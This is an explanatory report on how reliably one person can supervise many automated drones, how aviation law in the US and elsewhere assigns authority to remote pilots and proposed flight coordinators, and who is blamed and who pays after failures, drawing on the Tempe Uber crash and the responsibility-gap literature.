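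A supervisor of 20 aircraft who faces six real events a year in total would need nearly five years to reach 29. To show 99 percent reliability, she would need 299 consecutive successes, which would take about 50 years of real events.

The 29 faults also have to be of a similar kind. If the operator wants the same assurance for each of six types of fault, it needs 174 faults. A simulator programme of 80 faults a year would supply them in a little over two years. The operator could get results faster by pooling data from several supervisors, but that would measure the group's reliability and could hide a supervisor who misses half of all faults.

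A supervisor whose true reliability is exactly 90 percent would fail this test 95 times in 100, and even one who is 99 percent reliable would fail it about one time in four. An operator should therefore not discipline a supervisor for a single miss in 29.

Comparing supervisors with one another takes even more data. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. At the airport, each screener needed an average of 125 projected images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. For decisions that affect the individual, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images. They also found that a standard formula accurately predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests. If drone supervisors differ from one another as much as the screeners did, the formula gives a reliability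 of about 0.1 for six events a year, so about nine-tenths of the variation in their records would be due to chance.

High scores also make it harder to compare individuals. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that scores for cabin baggage did not reliably distinguish one screener from another, possibly because nearly all of them did so well. They recommended pooling data over time and using test items that represent the real threats.

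### When participants expect a fault

People who know they are in a trial expect something to happen. Before the weather change in the trial with Wing's pilots, for example, Adams and colleagues told most of the pilots to expect a new report within a particular 20-minute window, whereas a supervisor on an ordinary shift isn't told when to expect a change.

These trials are better at revealing failure than at proving success. Pilots who miss a weather change they have reason to expect will probably miss one on a normal day too. If they all notice it, the result is closer to an upper limit on what they would notice after weeks without an event. An operator can reduce this problem by running long sessions with few faults and by separately reporting how each participant responds to the first fault, which comes before they have learned what kind of test it is.

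Seeding faults during normal shifts comes closer to real conditions, but it also changes them. Adding 29 seeded faults a year to the six real events would give the supervisor one every 43 hours on duty instead of every 250. That should make her more alert, which is partly why airports use projected images. The result would then apply only while the seeding continued, so it would not cover an operator that tested its supervisors for a year to win approval and then stopped.

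Supervisors also have to treat every fault as real. Schwaninger has warned that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. Airports help prevent this with covert tests that use real objects. A drone operator can't safely cause a fault in a real aircraft over a street, but it could stage some faults with real drones over closed ground.

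### What the usual measures can show

Most studies of drone supervision measure the operator's workload, awareness, response times or actions, each of which covers only part of how oversight prevents harm. They don't measure prevented harm directly.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratings and sensors | Whether she has too much or too little to do | A fault she never noticed |
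| Awareness questions | What she knows at the moment of the question | Whether she would have looked without being asked, or acted in time |
| Response times | How quickly she acts | People who never respond, unless the study counts them as failures |
| Intervention logs | Which commands she gave and whether the aircraft carried them out | Faults she overlooked, and sound decisions to do nothing |

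Different measures of workload can give different results. In the trial with Wing's pilots, sensor readings placed average workload in the normal range, while the pilots' own ratings placed it in the underload range in every condition.

Awareness questions come closer to measuring what matters, but they can prompt the person to look. One of the four pilots who were slow to respond to the weather change in the first session paused departures between the first question about the system's status and the next. The question may have prompted the pilot to check, or the pilot may have been about to notice anyway. Adams and colleagues asked only about understanding and prediction, not about what the pilots had seen, so a wrong answer could not show whether a pilot had missed a change or misread it.

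Chancey and Politowicz designed a NASA study in which participants watch recordings of multi-vehicle flights. Researchers interrupt them with a memory task and, at random times, ask questions that test their awareness of the flights. The random timing makes it harder to prepare for a question, and the interruptions resemble real work. But participants can't change a recorded flight, so this method can't measure whether someone would act in time.

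The most useful measure of response time is the share of faults in which the command took effect before the deadline, counting every missing response as a failure.

Activity logs can make an inattentive supervisor look busy. In the block with the weather change, Wing's pilots clicked on aircraft, moved the map or consulted their documents about 35 times on average, compared with 37 in a quiet block. No one could tell from those totals that most of the pilots were slow to respond to the weather in the first session. A log is much more informative if the operator compares it with a record of every fault, including those the supervisor did nothing about.

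### How operators and regulators validate fleets now

The project Ljungren and McLaughlin describe led to an FAA waiver for flying several drones per operator beyond visual line of sight. The team used a safety analysis to identify every task that needed the operator's attention, and automated what it could. It used the time the remaining tasks took to calculate the most aircraft one person could theoretically handle, then checked that number in simulations and flight tests with operators of varying ability.

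This sequence is sensible, and the team was particularly concerned that an operator with divided attention would make a mistake or do nothing. It added visual and audible alerts, and a second person who could take over. The paper explains how the team arrived at a workable ratio, but it gives neither that ratio nor the share of faults that operators missed. It also describes no comparison with the automation alone, so it doesn't show how much harm the operators prevented.

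Manufacturers of crewed aircraft have a similar problem. They must state in their safety assessments how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report that manufacturers check these expectations by their own internal methods, and that the industry has no well-established document on how to do it. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two standards committees to address the subject, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

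Much of the work on common methods for fleets with several aircraft per person takes place in the NASA-sponsored group whose July 2025 meeting Aptima summarised. One subgroup was finishing a paper on how to choose measures beyond workload and awareness. Another was developing Monte Carlo simulations, which generate thousands of random sequences of events to see how often one person has to handle several exceptions at once. Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) reports that the group, by then renamed, was still developing its evaluation framework. The group intends the simulations to help operators assess safety before they apply to the FAA.

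Simulation can cover combinations of events too rare to wait for, such as three faults during a storm. But the probability that a supervisor will notice the second fault while dealing with the first has to be measured in people. Seeded faults and simulation therefore work well together, much as ASSURE combined pilots' measured performance with simulated encounters.

Both methods still depend on someone to think of the faults. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55 percent of them, and in more than 45 percent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. A test that draws all its faults from the operating manual would leave out the emergencies for which an operator most needs a person. The operator could ask engineers who don't train the supervisors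 to invent faults that no procedure covers, and use each fault only once.

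## What the law requires of the remote pilot in command

Aviation law makes one person, the pilot in command, responsible for each flight. Regulators wrote that rule for pilots who sit in the aircraft and later extended it to people on the ground. Under most current rules, a supervisor is responsible for every flight they oversee, even if they can prevent harm in only 29 percent of emergencies, as in the invented example.

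### One person with final authority

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. If the FAA asks, the pilot must explain the decision in writing.

Responsibility and authority go to the same person for practical reasons. Nobody can write rules for every emergency, so someone must be free to depart from the rules. A pilot who is responsible for the flight must be able to refuse an employer's instruction to continue it.

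Part 107, which covers most American drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), repeats this arrangement. Under the text in eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the government's online edition, the remote pilot in command has the same direct responsibility, final authority and emergency power. Section 107.19 adds three duties:

- The pilot must ensure that the aircraft poses no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property after a loss of control, whatever the cause.
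- The pilot must ensure that the flight complies with the regulations.
- The pilot must have "the ability to direct" the aircraft so that it complies.

A supervisor can meet the first duty largely before take-off, for example by choosing routes away from crowds. The third duty applies during the flight and is the closest Part 107 comes to requiring meaningful oversight. But the FAA interprets it generously in its advisory circular on Part 107. The pilot does not need a joystick, and commands such as "land now", "return home" or "fly to a new waypoint" are enough.

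By that standard, a supervisor can direct 20 aircraft if she has a working command for each. The standard does not cover whether she would notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

Part 107 is stricter when someone without a pilot certificate is at the controls, because the remote pilot in command must directly supervise that person and be able to take direct control immediately. An instructor beside one trainee can meet this requirement, but a supervisor of 20 aircraft who has no joystick can't meet it for any of them.

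Other duties are practical only if the pilot has time for each flight. Before take-off, the remote pilot in command must check the aircraft's condition, assess the weather, the airspace and the people below, and confirm that the control link works and the battery has enough charge. In the illustrative fleet, with flights of 10 minutes, two aircraft take off every minute. If the supervisor did nothing else, she would have 30 seconds for each set of checks, or six seconds with 100 aircraft. In practice, software has to do the checks, but she remains responsible for the result.

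Part 107 also forbids anyone from continuing a flight if they know, or have "reason to know", that the aircraft is no longer safe to fly. A supervisor who overlooks a warning on her screen does not know about the fault, but the warning arguably gave her reason to know. On that reading, more warnings could increase her legal exposure without improving her chance of noticing the right one.

### How a waiver multiplies the duties

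Section 107.35 bars anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. In its rulemaking document for small drones, the FAA discussed operating several aircraft under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Positive Control Risk", so the ban is partly about whether a pilot can keep control of each aircraft.

The FAA can waive the ban on one pilot flying several aircraft at once. It cannot waive section 107.19, which makes the pilot responsible for each aircraft, because section 107.205 does not list it among the Part 107 rules that can be waived. Under Wing's waiver for 100 drones, one pilot can therefore have 100 sets of duties at once. The waiver's conditions, such as alerts and airspace observers, are meant to make those duties manageable.

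The FAA's standard conditions for a Part 107 waiver also make a second person, a named "responsible person", directly responsible for the safety of the operations and for ensuring that the pilots comply. According to DroneLife (2025), even a waiver for a whole company had to be in one person's name, and that person carried the responsibility and liability. This person may be a manager who never sits at the control desk, but the remote pilot in command keeps final authority over each flight.

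Part 107 largely excludes paid delivery beyond the pilot's sight. It does not apply to air carriers, and the FAA can't waive its line-of-sight rule for carrying other people's property for pay. Wing and Zipline therefore hold air carrier certificates and fly deliveries under exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. Unless an exemption changes it, section 91.3 applies to these flights and again gives final authority to a pilot in command.

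The FAA recently gained a broader power to change such duties. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) describes a notice of 1 April 2026 on Section 927 of a 2024 law, which allows the FAA to waive any regulation for certain drone operations, including regulations that its ordinary waiver procedure does not cover. Applicants must show that the operation would be safe but, unlike applicants for an exemption, need not show a public benefit. In principle, the FAA could use this power to move final authority from the pilot to someone else.

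### Who may decide to break a rule

An approved procedure can set out what software should do in many emergencies, but only a person has the power to depart from the rules in one. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* points out that during a flight this power belongs only to the pilot in command, not to the company that operates the aircraft. Blanks, Cook and colleagues wrote the white paper for a committee of the standards organisation ASTM International. Contributors to the paper included Andy Lacher of NASA and employees of Wing and Wisk, which both want one person to supervise several aircraft.

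Suppose a drone is flying just below its 400-foot limit when a light aircraft approaches, and the safest escape is to climb to 450 feet. A supervisor who has 25 seconds and no other conflict to handle may be able to order the climb under her emergency power. If the software starts the climb by itself after one second, the drone may avoid the collision more reliably, but nobody with the legal power to break the height limit has decided to do so.

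Blanks and colleagues suggest that an operator could specify such actions in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. The climb would then no longer break a rule. But this works only for emergencies that engineers can foresee, and the main reason for giving a pilot emergency power is to handle those they can't.

The white paper also separates control authority from command authority. Software can fly the aircraft while a human pilot in command keeps the final decision. Airline crews divide the work this way when the captain lets the co-pilot fly. But the captain is watching the same aircraft and can take the controls, whereas a drone supervisor may be in command of an aircraft she hasn't looked at for several minutes.

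Blanks and colleagues leave open how command changes when one pilot is responsible for several flights. They also ask what the pilot needs to know about each flight, whether setting up the software beforehand counts as exercising command, and how far someone who can never control the aircraft directly can do a pilot in command's job. They recommend that the industry decide carefully where final authority should lie, but do not propose a particular person.

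They are clearer about the software's decisions, for which they argue the organisation that chooses, configures and operates the automation should remain accountable. Similarly, an airline that pays another company to overhaul an engine still has to ensure that the work was done properly. The organisation can remain accountable only if it can see how the software makes decisions and can adjust it. The manufacturer also has to define the software's limits.

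This puts the duty on an organisation with the time and data to meet it, but it does not yet relieve the pilot. Blanks and colleagues expect that, with today's technology, the pilot in command will probably remain accountable for actions taken on the flight deck even when someone or something else is flying.

### The proposed American roles

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal, called Part 108, that would end the pilot's central role for many drones that fly beyond visual line of sight. The rules would cover flights up to 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). They would not allow drones to carry people, so they would not cover passenger flights in Wisk's air taxi.

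The rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026. AVweb reported that it had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, since 10 July, and that the FAA had a statutory deadline of 7 December. The final text may assign duties differently from the proposal.

The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes two positions that the proposal would require the company operating the drones to fill. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and staff training. Flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither position would require an FAA airman or remote pilot certificate.

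The titles are confusing, because the flight coordinator would do the remote supervisor's job. The operations supervisor would be closer to a manager but have the authority that now belongs to the pilot. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide, quotes the proposal as making the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the drones a company flies. The coordinator would have "tactical oversight" and could monitor several drones at once.

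| | Remote pilot in command under Part 107 | Operations supervisor under the proposal | Flight coordinator under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Yes | Yes, over all the company's drones | No |
| Oversees the flight directly | Yes, or with observers | No | Yes |
| Needs an FAA pilot certificate | Yes | No | No |

The FAA proposed removing the remote pilot because software now does much of the pilot's work. According to DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), the agency argues that the industry increasingly relies on technology to keep flights safe, partly because nobody on board can do so. The delivery company DroneUp opposed the removal in its comments on the proposal.

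Coordinators would also have fewer ways to intervene than a traditional pilot, because they would give high-level commands through the automation instead of controlling the drone directly. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups warned this effectively rules out manual control. The manufacturer would therefore largely decide what a coordinator could do to fulfill her duty to intervene.

The manufacturer would also have to state how many aircraft one coordinator may oversee. Responsibility for a single flight would then be divided among four parties. The manufacturer sets that number and provides the commands, the company hires and trains the staff, the operations supervisor has final authority, and the coordinator watches the aircraft.

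### Final authority away from the control desk

The fact that the person watching lacks final authority matters when there is too little time to consult whoever has it. If a storm is approaching and the coordinator has 12 minutes before it is too late to recall the fleet, she can call the operations supervisor and ask whether to stop deliveries. If there are only 25 seconds to avoid a light aircraft, she or the software has to act without asking, so the operations supervisor can exercise authority over that decision only through instructions given beforehand.

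That can still be real control if the operations supervisor meets the tracing condition, as the safety manager did in the earlier failed-motor example. But a supervisor who signs the operations manual without understanding how the drones choose landing sites would have final authority in name only.

The split could also leave the coordinator unsure what she may do. Suppose a drone with four minutes of power left can't reach an approved landing site, and she sees an empty car park nearby. She can land it there if the company's procedures let her choose the site, but if only the operations supervisor can authorise a departure from the approved sites, she has to reach him within four minutes. To avoid this problem, the company has to delegate emergency decisions clearly before the flight.

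A disagreement about whether to stop would be harder to resolve under the proposed American roles. At Docklands, the pilot in command had the formal power to cancel the light show, although a more senior colleague said that conditions were suitable. Under the proposal, the operations supervisor would have the final authority that current rules give a pilot. A coordinator who wanted to stop while the supervisor wanted to continue would need the company's own procedures to support her.

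At US airlines, the pilot in command already shares some responsibility with an aircraft dispatcher on the ground, according to an FAA rule document in the Federal Register. The dispatcher helps decide whether a flight should leave and follows its progress, but the pilot remains in command once it is under way. The Part 108 proposal would instead give final authority to the person further from the flight.

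The coordinator can still fulfill her duty to intervene only if she can notice a problem and respond to it, and the proposed requirements do little to establish that she can. According to Pilot Institute, she would need five hours of supervised operating experience with the aircraft model, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. A trainee in the illustrative fleet who spent five hours watching 20 aircraft would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing even one event that needed a human. The company would also have to train her, but according to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, the company, not the FAA, would define that training.

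The proposed working-time limits are 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. A 14-hour day is more than three times as long as the sessions in the MIT experiment, in which people's undivided attention fell over the first three hours. A company could therefore comply and still give a coordinator a job that few people could do attentively.

### Duties outside the United States

Other regulators also divide duties between a pilot and an organisation, but most still expect someone to be the pilot. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that its member states are expected to adopt in national law.

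| Rules | Date of application | Responsible during the flight | Main duty of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 6, Part IV, on international flights by remotely piloted aircraft | 26 November 2026 | Remote pilot in command | Hold an operator certificate |
| Canada's rules for routine lower-risk flights beyond visual line of sight | 4 November 2025 | Pilot | Hold an operator certificate and appoint an accountable executive |
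| EU Regulation 2019/947 | 31 December 2020 | Remote pilot, unless the operation is autonomous | Set procedures and assign a remote pilot or the pilot's tasks |
| The UK's version of Regulation 2019/947 | 31 December 2020 | As in the EU | As in the EU |

ICAO's rules of the air, in Annex 2, make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a supervisor without manual control can still be responsible. The pilot in command also has final authority over the aircraft and may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary. To use this power well, she needs to know what is happening to that particular aircraft.

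Canada's requirement is more demanding. Section 901.32 of the Canadian Aviation Regulations bars a pilot who cannot take immediate control of the aircraft from operating a drone system. The regulations also let one pilot operate several drones at once if the system is designed for it, though more than five requires special permission. A pilot of five drones may be able to take immediate control of any one of them, but probably not of two that need intervention at the same time. Section 901.32 refers to a single aircraft and does not resolve this case.

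Under EU Regulation 2018/1139, the remote pilot of a drone flying automatically is the person who monitors its course and remains able to intervene and change that course "at any time". For the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk operations, Regulation 2019/947 also requires the pilot to avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft and to end the flight if continuing it might endanger people, property or other aircraft.

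These duties fit a person watching one drone. A person supervising 20 drones can end a dangerous flight only if she knows that it has become dangerous. A regulator could reasonably cite the words "at any time" to reject a ratio of drones to supervisors at which supervisors often respond too late. An operator could answer that the words require only that the command to end a flight always be available, much as the FAA interprets "the ability to direct" in its guidance.

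Regulation 2019/947 also covers autonomous operations, in which a pilot can't intervene. The operator does not have to assign a remote pilot to such a flight, but must ensure that someone or something is responsible for each of the pilot's tasks throughout the flight. This comes closer to matching duties with abilities than the traditional rule does, because the operator has to decide explicitly how to avoid other aircraft and when to end a flight.

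The UK kept this system when it left the EU's aviation rules. The UK's rule changes from 1 January 2026 mainly concern registration, product classes and electronic identification, so a remote pilot there has much the same role as one in the EU.

Under both the EU and UK rules, an operation is autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A supervisor of 20 drones with a "return home" button for each can intervene, so the operator can name her as the remote pilot, which gives her the duty to avoid collisions. If two of those drones come into conflict with other aircraft at once, she may respond to the second too late to fulfil that duty, even though the button works.

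## Who is blamed and who pays after a failure

A supervisor who responds too late may have broken her legal duty to avoid a collision. Separate bodies of law then determine whether she is punished and who compensates anyone injured.

Suppose one of the 20 drones in the illustrative fleet is flying towards a man working on a scaffold that went up that morning. The drone's sensors detect the scaffold 15 seconds before impact. The software could stop the drone by itself, but the manufacturer set it to alert the supervisor and wait for her decision, because automatic stops had delayed too many deliveries. The delivery company knew about this setting and kept it. The supervisor is rerouting another drone round a storm and misses the alert, and the drone hits and injures the man. In the company's own trials, even supervisors who were looking at the screen had needed at least 18 seconds to send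 the right command.

### Five kinds of liability

| Kind of liability | What someone has to prove | Who is most exposed in this accident |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory penalty | A breach of an aviation rule | The supervisor, the company or both |
| Criminal guilt | An offence, beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a blameworthy state of mind | Probably nobody, unless a manager knowingly ignored the danger |
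| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | The company |
| Strict liability | That the aircraft caused the injury | The aircraft's owner or operator |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | The manufacturer |

Even if nobody gets hurt, the FAA can fine drone operators and suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. It could cite the supervisor, as remote pilot in command, for letting the drone endanger someone, and the company for failing to check the route for new obstacles.

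Ordinary carelessness rarely amounts to a serious crime. In Arizona, for example, negligent homicide requires that a person fail to perceive a substantial risk, and that the failure depart grossly from what a reasonable person would have done. A supervisor who was busy saving another drone is far from meeting that definition, though a manager who had read the trial results and still relied on her to stop the drone is closer to it.

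In a negligence claim, the injured man seeks compensation from someone whose carelessness hurt him. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so even if the supervisor was careless, the company or its insurer would normally pay.

### When nobody could have acted in time

To win a negligence claim against the supervisor, the man has to show that she could have foreseen this kind of harm, that she failed to take reasonable care and that her failure caused his injury. The first is easy to show, because anyone who supervises drones knows that one might hit somebody. But she probably did take reasonable care, which means doing what a sensible supervisor would have done with 20 aircraft in the air and a storm approaching one of them.

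Even if she was careless, the claim fails on causation, because the man has to show that he would probably have escaped injury if she had been careful. The right command takes at least 18 seconds, so the drone would have hit him however closely she was watching. The claim would fail even if she had been asleep, although the company could still dismiss her and the FAA could still penalise her for sleeping.

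If some supervisors could have prevented the harm, the result depends on how often they would have succeeded. Civil courts usually ask whether the supervisor's inattention more likely than not caused the harm, meaning with a probability above 50 percent. If diligent supervisors prevent harm in 29 percent of such emergencies, as in the earlier invented example, her inattention probably made no difference. If they prevent it in 60 percent, her inattention probably caused the harm, and she or her employer may owe full damages. Some American courts award partial damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, mostly in medical cases.

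The claim against the company concerns decisions it made long before the flight. Its trials had shown that 15 seconds was too short, which clears the supervisor but also means the company's managers could foresee that a supervisor would fail. They could have asked the manufacturer to turn on the automatic stop, which would have prevented the injury if it worked.

Whether keeping the setting was careless depends partly on what the alternative would have cost. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which someone is careless if they omit a precaution for which

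B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose automatic stops would cost the company $20,000 a year in delays and prevent a $1 million injury with a probability of 5 percent a year. P × L is then $50,000, so the company should have paid for the delays.

The company could answer that the regulator had approved one supervisor for 20 aircraft. In American courts, following a regulation is usually evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. If the company had never run the trials, it could also say that it did not know how long supervisors took to respond. That defence is weak because a court can decide that a careful operator would have found out. But the man's lawyers would then have to establish the response times themselves, which would be expensive.

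### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there are accidents for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. In one of his examples, a NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, so society bears the cost.

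Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which terrain is safe. If it falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the loss. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias argues that as machines learn more in use, their makers lose the ability to predict what they will do, and nobody has enough control over the machines to be responsible for their actions. He also holds that human supervision is impossible when a machine knows more than its operator or acts too fast for a person to control.

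The scaffold accident does not leave a responsibility gap, even though the supervisor resembles the technician. The drone detected an obstacle and waited for the supervisor, as its makers intended, and the manufacturer and the company both had control over that behavior. A gap would be more plausible if the navigation software had learned on its own, after months of flights, to treat scaffolds as harmless.

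Even then, someone chose to fly a drone with unpredictable software above people. Matthias allows that a maker may be responsible for selling such a machine without proper warnings, but he rejects statistics as an answer, because someone who knows that 97 percent of a building's lifts run close to their best performance still can't predict what a particular lift will do. He is right that this makes it hard to blame a maker for a particular error, but it is a weaker objection to holding the maker responsible for the level of risk, which a company accepts when it launches thousands of flights with a known failure rate.

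### The moral crumple zone

While Matthias is concerned with what would be fair, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what tends to happen. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She mainly discusses how the public and the media assign blame, though she expects their perceptions to influence courts and official investigations.

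One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. French investigators also found problems with training and with the information the aircraft gave the crew, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

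Elish connects this pattern with how authorities certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is considered to have malfunctioned. If an authority accepted 15 seconds as enough warning for a drone supervisor, the scaffold accident would likewise be recorded as a correct alert and a missed response.

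Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The overdoses were not widely publicized until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident is immediately public and the machine has performed as designed.

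The idea should be applied carefully, because an operator with limited control can still do something wrong. Elish writes that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall. Calling them a crumple zone shows that others shared responsibility, but the pilots may still bear some of it.

At the July 2025 meeting on multi-aircraft operations at NASA's Langley centre, the panel of regulators was asked how to keep the human out of a moral crumple zone. According to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), they discussed how automation redistributes authority and responsibility. They also said that a person who must take over needs regular tasks to stay aware of the situation, which affects how many aircraft that person can supervise. Regular tasks might make a failure less likely, but they do not protect a supervisor who fails anyway. The published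 summary mentions no proposal for protecting that supervisor.

Lacher's *Accountability for AI Enabled Systems used in Critical Decision-making* (2024) offers a method that could help. For each step towards a safe outcome, an analyst records who or what performs it, with which tools, and which person or organisation is accountable for it. In the scaffold accident, the company would be accountable for keeping its obstacle map current and the manufacturer for the sensors. The chart would list the supervisor as the person who decides whether to stop. If the analyst also recorded the time available for each step, the chart would show before the first flight that she would not have enough time to make that decision.

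### The Tempe crash

The best-known case of a person blamed for failing to supervise a machine involved a car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had also limited the car's braking. It had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Its own software suppressed hard braking for one second after detecting a hazard, partly to give the operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not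 brake hard to reduce the impact.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she kept her phone, and investigators found that it had been streaming a video throughout. Her lawyers later said that the video was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a work messaging app on another phone.

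The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators. The investigators called prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so they treated her lapse as something Uber should have expected.

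The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil damages suits. Prosecutors decided separately whether to bring criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case to the local office. Fortune (2019) reported that she also recommended further police investigation of Vasquez. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts.

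Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

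The case partly fits Elish's account. Uber designed a system that depended on a person's attention and did little to keep that person attentive, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Unlike the supervisor in the scaffold accident, Vasquez could probably have prevented the death or at least made the impact less severe. Company policy also prohibited using a phone while driving.

A driver watching one car also has a much simpler task than a fleet supervisor. Vasquez had one vehicle to monitor and a direct view of the road, and her instructions were to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake. A supervisor has to look away from 19 drones to examine one, so if she is looking elsewhere when an alert appears, she may be doing her job. A closer parallel to Tempe would be a supervisor who watched television while a loud low-battery alert went unanswered for four minutes.

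The Tempe case also has limited legal value. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether her conduct amounted to negligent homicide, and no appeal court set a binding precedent. The case may have more practical influence, because prosecutors can now cite a supervisor's conviction, and supervisors know that Vasquez was convicted but the company that designed her job was not.

### How people divide the blame

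Experiments suggest that the public would tend to blame the supervisor. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes research on crashes in cars whose human and automated drivers share control. Participants put more blame on the driver who made a mistake if only one did, but blamed the human more than the machine if both did. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, thinks that courts might also tend to absolve car manufacturers, and that regulators may have to correct for this.

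In the scaffold accident, the drone failed to stop and the supervisor missed an alert. Responding to the alert would have changed nothing, but someone who doesn't know about the 18-second minimum response time will probably count her missed alert as an error. A lawyer defending her would therefore need to present the response times early and clearly.

Participants in these experiments judged imagined crashes, whereas jurors hear days of evidence and a judge's instructions on causation. Each human driver also had only one car to handle, and people might be more lenient towards someone with 20 aircraft to watch.

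In a study by Faas and colleagues, volunteers who had only one possible action felt less responsible for a drone's crash than the other volunteers did. A supervisor who has few commands available may therefore feel less responsible for an accident than outsiders think she is.

### Compensation without fault

Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove what the supervisor should have done. In the United Kingdom, section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner liable for injury or damage on the ground without proof of negligence, unless the victim's own negligence contributed. German law also makes the keeper of an aircraft, including an uncrewed one, liable without fault, up to a limit that depends on the aircraft's weight. American law varies by state, and in many states the injured person has to prove negligence.

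Under strict liability, the man on the scaffold only has to show that the drone injured him. The reasoning is that the company profits from flying over people who gain nothing from the flight and can't protect themselves. The company can insure against such accidents and spread the cost over its deliveries.

Product liability makes the manufacturer pay if a defect caused the injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A fleet bought over several years may therefore include some drones covered by the old law and others covered by the new one.

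A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The man could argue that a drone is defective if it detects a scaffold in time to stop but waits for a decision that no supervisor can make quickly enough. If the manufacturer had set a lower supervision ratio, it could reply that the company ignored that limit.

Several of the directive's provisions would help him:

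- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once he has presented a plausible claim.
- If the technology makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once he shows that it is likely.
- The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes him because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the injury.

The last of these matters most for the supervisor. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the injured man by showing that she missed the alert. It may still try to recover some of the money from the company, because the directive leaves claims between defendants to national law.

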